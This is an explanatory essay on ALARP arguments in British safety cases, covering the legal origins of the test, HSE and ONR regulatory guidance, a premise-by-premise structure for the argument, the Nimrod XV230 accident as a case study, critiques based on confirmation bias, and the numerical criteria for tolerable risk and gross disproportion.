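# ALARP Arguments in Safety Cases and the Assessment of Control Effectiveness

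## Safety cases, residual risk and where ALARP comes from

A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, for regarding a system as safe enough to use for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore platforms and railways write them. In Britain the argument normally also has to show that the remaining risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A risk meets that standard when every further safety measure would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth. The test goes back to a mining case the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. Parliament made "reasonably practicable" the general standard for British workplaces in 1974, and regulators now apply the test to nuclear reactors and, more recently, to artificial intelligence.

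### The basic terms

Hazard and risk can be explained with a wet staircase, an example from *ALARP "at a glance"*, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, wrote as an introduction for its new staff. Suppose that rain blows onto the front steps of a shop. The water is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. For HSE, the risk combines the likelihood that someone slips with how badly the fall would injure them. A probability of one in a thousand describes a risk only when it is tied to a particular harm, such as a bruise or a broken hip.

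To deal with the water, the shopkeeper can fit non-slip strips, which make a fall less likely, and a handrail, which lets a person who slips recover before hitting the ground. Each is a control, meaning a measure that prevents a harmful event or limits its consequences. With both in place, a customer in worn shoes may still fall on a wet morning, and the risk that remains is called the residual risk. The shopkeeper is the duty holder, which HSE defines as the person or organisation that creates the risk and is legally responsible for managing it.

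The greater the initial risk, the more rigour HSE expects from the duty holder. Its principles for inspectors, which date from 2001, say that everyday hazards, such as a flight of steps, rarely need an explicit evaluation because established good practice already settles which controls are enough. At a nuclear site, by contrast, Licence Condition 23 requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to identify the limits and conditions that keep the operation safe. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses the sites, expects the safety case to demonstrate ALARP as well, as it explains in its guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*.

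### Why some risk always remains

HSE warns its staff against believing that a workplace that meets the ALARP standard will have no accidents. The only way to remove all the risk of an activity is to stop the activity. The shopkeeper could prevent every slip on the steps by bricking them up, but customers would then be unable to come in. While the steps are in use, the strips can wear smooth, people sometimes run, and occasionally something happens that no designer foresaw.

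Controls also bring risks of their own. A scaffold fan, a platform that catches objects falling from a building site, protects passers-by, but the scaffolders who fit it may fall. HSE treats the scaffolders' fall as a separate hazard, which needs its own controls. HSE's view is that the duty holder should leave a measure out if the risk it introduces, even when properly managed, is greater than the risk it would prevent. Where the new risk comes from the same hazard, the duty holder subtracts it from the measure's benefit. For example, the benefit of an extractor that blows workshop fumes into the street is the reduction in risk to the workers minus the increase in risk to the neighbours.

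Someone therefore has to decide how much risk to leave in place, and the people who decide are seldom the only ones exposed to it. A shop's customers do not choose its handrail, and a family living beside a chemical works does not choose its valves and has no practical way to inspect them. The owner chooses, and saves money by installing fewer or cheaper controls. This is a good reason to make the owner justify the residual risk to somebody else, in writing if many lives depend on it. An inspector or a court can then check which further controls the owner considered and why the owner rejected them.

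### Edwards v National Coal Board

The test comes from a case about a miner named Edwards, who was killed when part of a mine roadway gave way. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether it had been reasonably practicable for the National Coal Board, the state body that ran Britain's coal mines, to make the roadway's roof and sides secure. Securing them was physically possible, but that did not settle whether the law required the Board to do it.

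Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The mine owner must weigh the "quantum of risk" on one side of a scale against the sacrifice needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble, on the other. The owner escapes liability only by showing that the risk is insignificant beside the sacrifice, so that the two are in gross disproportion. British safety specialists still use Asquith's image of the scales. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows.

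HSE, which quotes both judges, interprets "gross" as a bias on the side of safety, so a duty holder must still adopt a control that costs somewhat more than its benefit. The courts have never fixed how much more is too much, and HSE has not produced a formula either. Inspectors may not take account of a firm's size or finances, so a struggling company has to fit the same machine guard as a rich one.

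### The 1974 Act and its two acronyms

*Edwards* was a dispute about a mine. The UK Parliament's *Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974* put the same phrase at the centre of the law for nearly all work. Section 2(1) obliges every employer to protect the health, safety and welfare of employees while they work, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 2(2) spells this out, beginning with safe plant and safe systems of work. Section 3 extends the duty to people whom the employer does not employ but whom the business may affect, such as customers and neighbours. (ONR's guide cites section 2(2) for the duty to the public, apparently by mistake.)

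An employer can break these duties without hurting anyone. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger rather than actual danger. A chemical works with a corroded valve is therefore in breach before the valve fails, if replacing it is reasonably practicable.

The Act uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP), but engineers and risk specialists usually say ALARP. SFAIRP describes how far a duty holder must go, and ALARP describes the level of risk once the duty holder has gone that far. HSE and ONR apply the same tests to both, though some practitioners in Australia distinguish them more sharply. The draft 2026 edition of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* keeps to the British position but adds that people should use the wording of the law in legal proceedings.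 The regulations on major chemical accidents instead require "all necessary measures", which HSE regards as equivalent to ALARP.

### Why goal-setting law calls for an argument

A speed limit is a prescriptive rule, so measuring a driver's speed shows whether they complied. ONR gives the example of a fixed numerical limit on radiation dose, and notes that a prescriptive duty may instead fix the means, for instance by requiring a firm to consult a named party. A goal-setting duty states the result and leaves the method to the duty holder. Most of the 1974 Act and many of the regulations under it work this way. HSE notes exceptions for more dangerous work. Some substances and activities have specific legal requirements, and a firm needs HSE's consent before it begins certain activities of particular public concern.

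Goal-setting duties stay applicable for longer than prescriptive rules as technology changes. A regulation on the height of a guard around a lathe doesn't cover a robot arm, while the duty to protect people so far as is reasonably practicable covers both machines. HSE values this approach because it leaves room for new methods, but admits the drawback that both duty holders and inspectors have to exercise judgement. An inspector can quickly check compliance with a prescriptive rule using a tape measure, but cannot tell by looking whether the strips and handrail on a shop's steps are enough, because that depends on what else the shopkeeper could have done and the reasons for not doing it.

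ONR reduces the ALARP demonstration to two questions: what more could be done to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it be done? The duty holder of a dangerous installation answers them in the safety case. ONR acknowledges that no statute requires a separate document headed "ALARP", but it expects to find the evidence in the safety case, and a court would want to see it too. Duty holders with ordinary risks can keep their answer short by adopting relevant good practice, the controls that a regulator accepts as normally sufficient. Those with a new technology often have little good practice to adopt, so they have to rely more on their own argument.

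### Who must prove what, and to whom

HSE instructs its staff to presume that a duty holder should implement a risk-reducing measure unless the duty holder shows that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate. In criminal trials, Section 40 of the 1974 Act likewise requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. This is unusual, because the prosecution ordinarily has to prove every part of a criminal case. It gives duty holders a strong motive to record the options they rejected, since they will find it hard to justify leaving out a cheap control they never considered.

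Regulators make the first and usually the only judgement. HSE can reject a safety case, order improvements, stop dangerous work and prosecute. It reports that its prosecutions led to more than 300 convictions in 2024/25, and penalties include up to two years in prison and unlimited fines. But the courts have the final say on what the law requires. HSE describes its principles as its own view of what the courts have decided, and ONR calls relevant good practice a regulatory policy concept with no legal basis. A regulator's opinion of good practice would probably persuade a court, but a duty holder is free to take another route if the risk ends up ALARP, and in a disputed case a court decides whether it did. An ALARP argument may therefore have to convince both the inspector who first reads it and, years later after an accident, a judge.

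### How the guidance stands

The British regulator, HSE, announced in June 2025 that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which it published in 2001 and lightly updated in 2003. It now directs readers to the National Archives for the old version and appears not to have issued a replacement by early December 2026. The 2001 text is still useful as a detailed account of how HSE has understood the law, and its central test comes from *Edwards*, which HSE has no power to change. HSE says that the principles of its separate framework for deciding which risks are tolerable have not changed and that it still relies on them.

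The current version of ONR's guide, Issue 12.3, dates from October 2025, and ONR has scheduled its next review for January 2029, though politics may bring that forward. In November 2025 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, blamed a culture of excessive caution for how slowly Britain builds nuclear plants. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* called for the safety case to return to its original purpose as a document for duty holders to use, instead of a paper exercise to win approval. The review also proposed replacing the test of gross disproportion with the question of what is proportionate to the risk. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, welcomed this proposal as giving effect to an observation in a later case, *Quantum v Baker*.

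Ministers accepted much of this. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, described nuclear safety cases as excessively detailed and promised concise, practical ones that duty holders own and understand. The government also undertook to define the legal test in legislation for the nuclear industry, and hoped to finish by the end of 2026. Ministers told Parliament in a written statement, *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), that the change would not reduce protection for workers or the public. Whether they are right will depend on how the test is drafted, because the bias towards safety that HSE finds in *Edwards* lies in the word "gross", and a test of plain proportionality would remove it.

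Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of September 2026 that the Centre for British Progress had found significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations. Clarified definitions of risk were more than 90 days late. ONR has moved faster on the parts it can change alone. It told ministers in September that it had published revised safety case guidance (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026), and it has issued a policy on how inspectors should use relevant good practice. Over the summer it also consulted on new assessment principles, with the final text due in December 2026 (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). The reformers want shorter arguments, and some of them want it to be easier to refuse a control,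 but they do not propose that duty holders stop giving reasons. Their plans would not change the 1949 test outside the nuclear industry.

### HSE's position on AI

HSE has decided that AI needs no separate safety law at work. It published its position in January 2026, according to HSE Network's trade summary, *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). HSE argues that the 1974 Act applies whatever the technology because it sets goals without prescribing how to achieve them. An employer whose use of AI affects health and safety at work must assess the risk and put controls in place to reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable. The assessment should cover cyber security threats as well as accidents. HSE also regulates AI in the design, manufacture and supply of machinery and other products for the workplace.

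This establishes that the duty exists but gives little guidance on how to meet it. HSE writes that, as benchmarks develop, it wants AI risk to stop being novel and firms to manage it like any other risk. For now, then, an employer who installs an AI system has few accepted benchmarks to cite. In a later version of the statement, HSE lists new guidance on how health and safety regulation applies to AI among its tasks for 2026/27. On 10 June 2026, HSE and the government's Regulatory Innovation Office launched a project to write the first joint industry guidance on collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people.

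## The ALARP argument, premise by premise

The conclusion of an ALARP argument is that nothing more is reasonably practicable. This is a claim about everything the duty holder has not done, so no single test or inspection can establish it. The duty holder has to build it from smaller claims that an inspector can check separately:

1. The duty holder has found the foreseeable hazards.
2. Relevant good practice is in place.
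3. None of the risks is intolerable.
4. The duty holder has searched systematically for further controls.
5. Each control that the duty holder refused is grossly disproportionate.
6. The duty holder has judged the risks together as well as one by one.
7. The duty holder will review the judgement.

No regulator prescribes this list, but ONR asks for evidence on every item in it in its guide. Miller's *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP* (2019) lists eleven points that overlap heavily with these. Miller leaves out tolerability, on the ground that the law does not mention it, and adds points on whether each barrier works and is independent of the others.

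Five of the premises are needed to answer ONR's two questions, which are what more could be done and why it has not been done. To answer the first, a duty holder needs to know the hazards, the accepted controls and the remaining options (premises 1, 2 and 4). To answer the second, the duty holder needs a good reason for rejecting each option, and the reasons must still hold when the risks are added up (premises 5 and 6). The other two premises are needed because the risk to people may be too high even when the duty holder has nothing more to do (premise 3), and because the answers can become wrong over time (premise 7).

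### Premise 1: the foreseeable hazards

If a hazard is missing from the list, nobody looks for controls against it, and the rest of the argument omits it too. ONR asks duty holders to assess risks that are reasonably foreseeable and within their control or influence, and the law does not require them to imagine everything. Miller cites guidance on offshore safety cases under which an operator should foresee a helicopter hitting the platform but need not foresee an airliner doing so. In *McLean v Remploy* (1994), the court decided that an employer could not have foreseen a practical joke.

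The usual evidence is the record of a structured study, in which a team goes through the design part by part and asks what could go wrong with each. Reports of past incidents and interviews with operators and maintenance staff fill in what the drawings don't show. The premise is false if the team studied the equipment as designed but it has since corroded, or if nobody on the team had ever operated it.

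It can also be false because the team dismissed a combination of failures too quickly. A large pipe rupture, an unfavourable wind and a failed shutdown system may together be too improbable to consider, but only if the three are independent. Two shutdown systems that look separate may share a component that wears out after a fixed time, or a technician who makes the same calibration mistake on both. At the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005, an alarm that should have stopped the pumps failed and a tank overflowed. Miller points out that a tank filling on a Sunday with nobody there was foreseeable, though an analyst might have relied on staff to notice.

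### Premise 2: relevant good practice

ONR explains the term "relevant good practice" word by word. A "practice" can be a piece of equipment such as a relief valve, but also a maintenance schedule, a training programme or a method of analysis. "Good" means good enough to reduce the risk to ALARP. Best practice may be the highest standard of control, which is more than the law requires, and ONR tells its inspectors that they should not normally consider it. "Relevant" means the practice fits the circumstances. A standard for a fuel tank in the open air may be little help with the same tank in a basement, where vapour cannot disperse.

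ONR ranks the sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court:

- Approved Codes of Practice come first, because they have a special legal status. Under section 17 of the 1974 Act, if the accused did not follow a relevant part of a code, the court treats the breach as proved unless it is satisfied that the accused complied in some other way.
- Guidance that regulators publish comes second.
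- Other written sources come third, including national and international standards and the guides of industry bodies and professional institutes.
- Unwritten but well-established practice in an industry comes last.

ONR discourages duty holders from picking parts out of several standards when one authoritative standard covers the whole subject.

A duty holder has limited freedom to depart from good practice. ONR may ask for evidence that the alternative reduces the risk by as much, and does not usually accept less protection than current good practice gives. A duty holder also may not use a cost-benefit analysis to drop good practice unless the replacement is demonstrably as good or better.

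Good practice usually makes detailed analysis unnecessary because other people have already done the weighing. HSE describes good practice as the outcome of discussion with stakeholders about what is ALARP. A duty holder with a typical tank on a typical site would repeat their work and reach the same answer. *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration* (Rushton and Finch, 2018) therefore reduces the shortest demonstration to the claims that the activity falls entirely within the scope of relevant good practice and that the duty holder follows it. In the longest demonstration, the duty holder reviews how much of the activity good practice covers, closes the gaps, explores additional measures, and then adopts each one or justifies leaving it out. The argument thus depends mostly on premise 2 for an ordinary site, and mostly on premises 4 and 5 for new technology, which has little good practice to follow.

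To support the premise, a duty holder compares the plant with the standard clause by clause and produces inspection records to show that the controls are in place. The most common weakness is a standard that covers only part of the activity. The standard may also be out of date, since good practice changes with knowledge and technology. ONR expects the operators of old plants to compare them with modern standards, including standards that did not exist when the plant was built. If a full upgrade is not reasonably practicable, the operator should look for a partial one.

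### Premise 3: no intolerable risk

The duty to reduce risk to ALARP and the judgement that a risk is tolerable are separate. ONR accepts that a risk can be unacceptable even though the duty holder has done everything reasonably practicable, and that a risk can be very low although the duty holder has not yet shown that it is ALARP. The duty holder needs to settle both in the safety case, and so also compares the estimated risk with regulators' published limits.

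The risk estimate is the weak point. Miller reports an HSE-sponsored controlled study in which different consultants' predictions of risk varied by a factor of ten thousand. Many duty holders avoid figures and instead place each hazard on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. Miller objects that people understand words such as "remote" differently, and that a matrix often leaves open whether the likelihood is per task, per year or over the life of the equipment. For example, a failure with a chance of one in a thousand per aircraft per year sounds remote, but a fleet of 20 aircraft flying for 30 years has a 45% chance of at least one such failure.

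### Premise 4: the search for further controls

ONR calls the search "optioneering" and wants it to begin with the safest option. The duty holder first tries to eliminate the hazard, for example by switching to a hydraulic fluid that does not burn, and then to reduce it, for example by storing less of a dangerous chemical. The duty holder controls what remains only after these steps, putting engineered protection ahead of procedures, and measures that protect everyone ahead of those that protect individuals. The record should cover partial options, combinations, and whether a simple measure could go in now while a better one is under construction.

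Menon, Bloomfield and Clement, in *Interpreting ALARP*, put the claim into mathematical form. Slightly rearranged, it runs as follows. Take a design with risk R and cost C. The design is ALARP if there is no alternative with a lower risk R′ and a cost C′ that either costs no more or satisfies

(R − R′) / (C′ − C) > k

where k is the smallest reduction in risk per pound that still obliges the duty holder to spend the money. The formula compares whole designs. A depot with every sensible alarm fitted may therefore fail the test because a different layout would have been safer at the same price.

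The claim that "there is no alternative" covers every possible design, but a team can only compare the ones it thought of. Menon and colleagues point out that this finite set may not contain an ALARP design, and conclude that the duty holder must justify the search itself. Useful evidence includes who took part, which incident reports and suppliers they consulted, and whether they looked at how other industries control the same hazard. A list that contains only the chosen design and a few prohibitively expensive alternatives suggests that somebody wrote it after making the decision.

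### Premise 5: the reasons for refusal

The duty holder must give a reason for rejecting each option left over from the search. ONR treats this as primarily a qualitative judgement, and accepts cost-benefit analysis as support but never as the only argument. The duty holder may count lost profit as part of the sacrifice, but if the work extends a shutdown that would have happened anyway, only the profit lost on the extra days counts. Costs that fall on another company do not count.

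The best reasons for rejecting a control often concern what it would achieve. Miller describes a dispute over whether to shut down an offshore gas platform whenever its fire-fighting system failed, as good practice suggested. Analysis showed that the system could not have stopped a fire from spreading and would have produced large amounts of superheated steam. The technicians who maintained it also had to travel by helicopter. The case against the shutdown did not depend on a precise accident frequency.

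Miller contrasts this with the railway industry's rejection of an automatic train protection system before the Ladbroke Grove collision of 1999, which killed 31 people. The industry relied partly on a cost-benefit analysis based on average data. Averages do not show that the signal the driver passed was on a curve, shortly after a low bridge, and partly hidden by electrification equipment. Lord Cullen's inquiry nevertheless found the analysis sound, and Miller accepts that there were other good arguments against the system, including concerns about its reliability.

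Miller concludes from cases like these that duty holders should stop predicting the frequency of rare accidents altogether. ONR's more moderate position is easier to defend, because someone who argues in words that a control would bring little benefit is also making an estimate, and a numerical estimate is easier to challenge than a verbal one. But Miller is right that a number derived from averages cannot justify rejecting a control at a site with a known peculiarity.

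### Premise 6: the risks together

Menon and colleagues examined real safety cases from several industries and found a common argument that the system's risk is ALARP because the risk from each hazard is. This step typically comes with no justification and is often invalid.

One reason is that one control can reduce several hazards. Suppose a gas detector costs £90,000 and would reduce three fire hazards, and the test would require the owner to spend up to £40,000 on each reduction. If the owner assesses the hazards one at a time, they reject the detector each time. Together, the three reductions justify spending up to £120,000, so the owner has to install it.

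The opposite error occurs when hazards share a control that cannot serve them all at once. An operator may have time to respond to any one of five alarms but not to all five. A single failure can also disable controls that the analyst counted separately, and some controls work against each other. Menon and colleagues give the example of a submarine, where a measure against fire may make drowning more likely.

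Organisational boundaries make this harder. If one team is responsible for military training and another for operations, the training team can reduce its own risk by flying only in daylight, but the crews' first night flight will then be on a mission. Each team may have a good ALARP argument, but nobody has examined the total risk. ONR therefore expects the operator of a nuclear site to consider the site as a whole, including conventional hazards, every group of people exposed, and both short-term and long-term risk. Suitable evidence would be an estimate of the total risk and a record of which controls share power supplies, staff or maintenance.

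### Premise 7: review

No one can observe a future review, so the evidence has to be the arrangements for it: a named person, a date, a list of events that trigger an earlier review, and a record of what previous reviews changed. ONR regards the duty as continuous because new equipment becomes available, plants age and their use changes.

DE&S's *ALARP in a Military Equipment Capability Context* (2013), a leaflet from the procurement arm of the Ministry of Defence (MOD), states that an existing risk does not immediately stop being ALARP when a better control appears, but the duty holder must introduce that control as soon as is reasonably practicable and use interim measures until then. If the programme is delayed, particularly for financial reasons, the equipment loses its ALARP status. Premise 7 is false in practice when the safety case is filed away and the people who would notice a change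 have never seen it.

### The argument as a diagram

Safety engineers often draw such arguments in goal structuring notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed. A rectangle contains a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram contains a strategy, which is how the author divides a claim into smaller ones. A circle refers to a piece of evidence. Rounded boxes give context, and ovals give assumptions and justifications. Arrows run down from each claim to whatever supports it, and a small diamond under a claim marks it as not yet supported.

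For a fuel depot, the rectangle at the top would read "The residual risk of the depot is ALARP". Rounded boxes beside it would define the site, its operations and the test from *Edwards*. A parallelogram underneath would state the strategy, which is to answer the two questions and then check the result. Three rectangles hang from it:

- "We have identified every further control worth considering", with premises 1, 2 and 4 below it.
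- "We have a sound reason for every control we refused", with premises 5 and 6 below it.
- "The remaining risk is tolerable and we will keep it under review", with premises 3 and 7 below it.

The circles at the bottom represent the hazard study, the comparison with standards, the record of options, the reasons for refusal and the review schedule. If the argument relies on two shutdown systems failing independently, an oval should state that assumption so that a reader can question it.

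The diagram makes a missing branch easy to see, but an arrow only records the author's opinion that one thing supports another. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls GSN drawings that were yards long and warns against taking comfort in complexity. He also describes a trap identified by Tim Kelly, a York specialist in the notation. An author writes "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" in a box and refers the reader to the hazard log, the project's register of hazards, although the log is much less clear-cut.

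### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had just refuelled in the air. Fuel had most probably overflowed, collected in a compartment beside a fuel tank and ignited on a hot-air duct. The crew could not reach the compartment, which had no automatic fire suppression.

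The MOD had required safety cases for military aircraft since September 2002, and the Nimrod's was complete by 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases and an MOD project team carried out the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. They concluded that the aircraft was safe. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss of Nimrod XV230 for the government, which published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary is reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, from the training company Parallel Project Training. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that a careful one would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

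BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. At the handover meetings in 2004 it gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. It had left H73, the risk of fire from the hot-air duct, both open and unclassified. The MOD team later classified H73 as "Tolerable", but Haddon-Cave found that it plainly was not. The team's leader, Baber, said that they had graded an explosion in the compartment as "improbable" and that a higher grade would have led to further action, Army Technology reported. According to FlightGlobal, the RAF's own Board of Inquiry listed the over-optimistic classification among the factors that contributed to the loss.

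Premise 3 was therefore false. Premises 4 and 5 had almost no content for H73, because nobody had completed the analysis that would have produced options. Haddon-Cave notes that the safety case did not deal with the lack of fire suppression in the compartment, despite the obvious danger of fuel so close to a hot pipe. The MOD cannot have shown that a suppression system was grossly disproportionate if nobody preparing the safety case considered one.

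Premise 1 failed in a less simple way. The duct was on the list of hazards, but BAE Systems had not assessed it properly, and the safety case did not identify the danger from the refuelling system. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, were the people most likely to know about leaks, but none of them took part and very few knew that the safety case existed. On premise 2, Baber called it a "fundamental design flaw" to have fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe. A serious comparison with modern practice should have revealed the same flaw.

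The aircraft's history suggests that premise 6 failed too. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct in about 1969. British Aerospace extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. A fire needed both fuel and heat, so an engineer who judged the refuelling equipment and the duct separately could have passed both.

Premise 7 had failed before XV230's last flight. In November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". A widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years contributed to this failure. That record was weaker evidence than it looked, because the fleet was older than it had been for most of that period and the RAF had been using it more intensively since the late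 1990s.

The accident also led to a dispute about what ALARP permits while repairs are pending. The coroner recommended grounding the fleet until certain repairs were complete, but Haddon-Cave replied that this misunderstood ALARP. The later DE&S leaflet allows the forces to keep using equipment before a permanent repair, but only for a closely defined operational need, with interim controls in place and a fully costed programme for the repair. Its overriding principle is that nobody may operate equipment whose risks the MOD has not formally assessed, justified and declared "ALARP & Tolerable". Under that rule, an aircraft with 40% of its hazards open could not have flown routine missions.

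### The objection from confirmation bias

The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case expected to find that the aircraft was safe, and they concluded that it was. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, argued that the method encourages this. Someone who has to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence in favour and give less attention to evidence against, a tendency known as confirmation bias. Leveson would rather have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes how closely these criticisms match those of Haddon-Cave, who called military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

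Leveson also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates", as quoted in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. This is weak evidence against safety cases, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any form of regulation and governments tend to demand safety cases where the hazards are greatest. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 discussion on a safety engineering mailing list, wrote that a regime of safety cases may produce more false conclusions that a system is safe than a regime of prescribed measures does, but that calling this "confirmation bias" does not explain it.

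Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They argue that some other criticisms rest on false premises, such as the claim that engineers only ever write the safety case at the end of development. They add that every safety activity is open to the question of whether it is worth its cost. This answers the suggestion that safety cases are uniquely unproven, but it isn't evidence that they work.

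Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he still called "invaluable" in 2017, but proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. Kelly and another York professor, John McDermid, similarly advised authors to argue that "the risks are controlled" and to point out where they are not. A new name alone would do little. Haddon-Cave defines a Risk Case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP", so the author's task is still to confirm something.

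Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) include objections, called "defeaters", in the argument itself. They attach them to claims in the templates for autonomous systems that they wrote for the MOD's research laboratory. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for it. The author has to answer each one, usually by adding claims and evidence. For premise 1, a known hazard missing from the list would be a rebutting defeater, and the absence of maintenance staff from the study would be an undercutting one. Bloomfield and colleagues also held workshops at which outside experts reviewed the templates and looked for defeaters. Outside review helps because authors are poorly placed to find objections they have overlooked.

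The first question in an ALARP argument is which controls are missing, and this gives some protection against a false conclusion. A critic can defeat the argument by naming one affordable control that the duty holder never considered, without having to prove that the system is dangerous. The protection is lost if the only people who ask the question want the answer to be "none". QinetiQ, the MOD's independent adviser for the Nimrod, signed off BAE Systems' work without having read any of BAE's reports. The engineers at Kinloss, who maintained the aircraft and whose colleagues flew in it, had a much stronger reason to look for faults.

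## Tolerable risk and gross disproportion

An ALARP argument uses numbers at two points. The duty holder compares the estimated risk with limits published by the regulator, HSE, to show that no risk is intolerable (premise 3). The duty holder may also compare the cost of a refused control with the value of the harm it would prevent, to show that the control is grossly disproportionate (premise 5). The formula for this second comparison is simple, but no court has fixed how far the cost must exceed the value of the harm prevented to be grossly disproportionate.

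### The three regions

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (HSE, 2001) sets out the framework that British regulators use. HSE draws it as a triangle with three regions. The top is the unacceptable region, where HSE would rule out an activity whatever its benefits, unless the duty holder can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. The middle is the tolerable region, for risks that people put up with in return for something they want, such as a job or a supply of electricity, on the understanding that the duty holder has assessed the risk properly, keeps it ALARP and reviews it. Practitioners therefore often label this region "tolerable if ALARP". The bottom is the broadly acceptable region, where the risks are comparable to those people regard as trivial in daily life.

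HSE states the boundaries as an individual's annual risk of death. The upper limit is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. For both groups, a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A worker who spent 40 years at the upper limit would have about a 4% chance of being killed by the job.

The upper limits are based on fairness. If everyone has a right to a minimum level of protection, a large benefit to other people cannot justify exposing one person to an extreme risk. In the two lower regions, HSE relies mainly on comparing costs with benefits. It expects good practice in all three regions but does not require the best available technology everywhere, because furniture makers would then have to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory.

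In practice the limits rarely determine whether a risk is tolerable. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying, both far below the limit for workers. HSE calls its figures guidelines, and it uses a stricter one where reducing risk is cheap. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if the risk to a resident would exceed 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of the limit for people who already live there. The stricter figure applies because refusing permission costs much less than altering an existing site.

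### Why a tolerable risk may not be ALARP

"Tolerable" describes the size of a risk, while "ALARP" describes what the duty holder has done about it. In the late 1990s, for example, the average risk to the British public from fire, explosion and carbon monoxide caused by gas in the home was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, which is in the broadly acceptable region. But some landlords had skipped cheap safety checks on their tenants' heaters, so they had not reduced the risk to those tenants to ALARP, and HSE took enforcement action.

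The owner of an old plant may have fitted every reasonable control and still expose workers to a risk of 1 in 500 a year. The owner has met the ALARP duty, but the risk is unacceptable. ONR expects an operator in this position to stop using the facility unless there is no safer alternative.

ONR has turned the framework into nine numerical targets for nuclear sites. Each has a Basic Safety Level, above which the risk is unacceptable, and a Basic Safety Objective, below which it is broadly acceptable. ONR does not usually seek further improvements when a risk is below the objective, but the operator's legal duty remains the same, so failing to fit a cheap control is still a breach.

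### Accidents that kill many people

Limits on individual risk can fail to account for the risk of a disaster. For example, each of the 10,000 people in a town beside a chemical works might have a 1 in a million chance each year of being killed by an accident there, which is at the edge of the broadly acceptable region. But the town can expect 0.01 deaths a year, and if the only possible accident would kill 50 people at once, its frequency must be 1 in 5,000 a year.

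HSE sets a limit for societal risk, the risk of many deaths in one event. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from studies of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk there just tolerable after improvements. HSE applies the limit directly only to major industrial sites and warns that it may not suit the risk of a dam bursting or a crush in a stadium.

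HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a circular for inspectors of major chemical sites, extended the limit to accidents of other sizes by assuming that the tolerable frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths. This gives a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for accidents killing 100 or more people.

It is less clear how much worse one large accident is than several small ones. HSE believes that society is more averse to one accident killing ten people than to ten accidents killing one each. But the circular reported that research had questioned giving this aversion a mathematical weight, and it favoured counting expected deaths. By that measure, a 1 in 1,000 chance of ten deaths equals a 1 in 100 chance of one. An assessor who thinks the first is worse has to allow for the difference when judging what counts as gross disproportion.

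### The test as a formula

A duty holder may refuse a control on grounds of cost only if

cost ÷ (deaths prevented × value of a prevented death) > disproportion factor

The number of deaths prevented is an expected value over the life of the control, usually a small fraction of one. The disproportion factor is the ratio of cost to benefit above which the cost is grossly disproportionate. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million and the factor is 10, the duty holder must be willing to spend up to £20 million per expected death prevented. In the formula by Menon and colleagues, the constant k is the smallest reduction in risk per pound that still obliges the duty holder to pay. When risk is measured in expected deaths, k in this example is 1 divided by £20 million.

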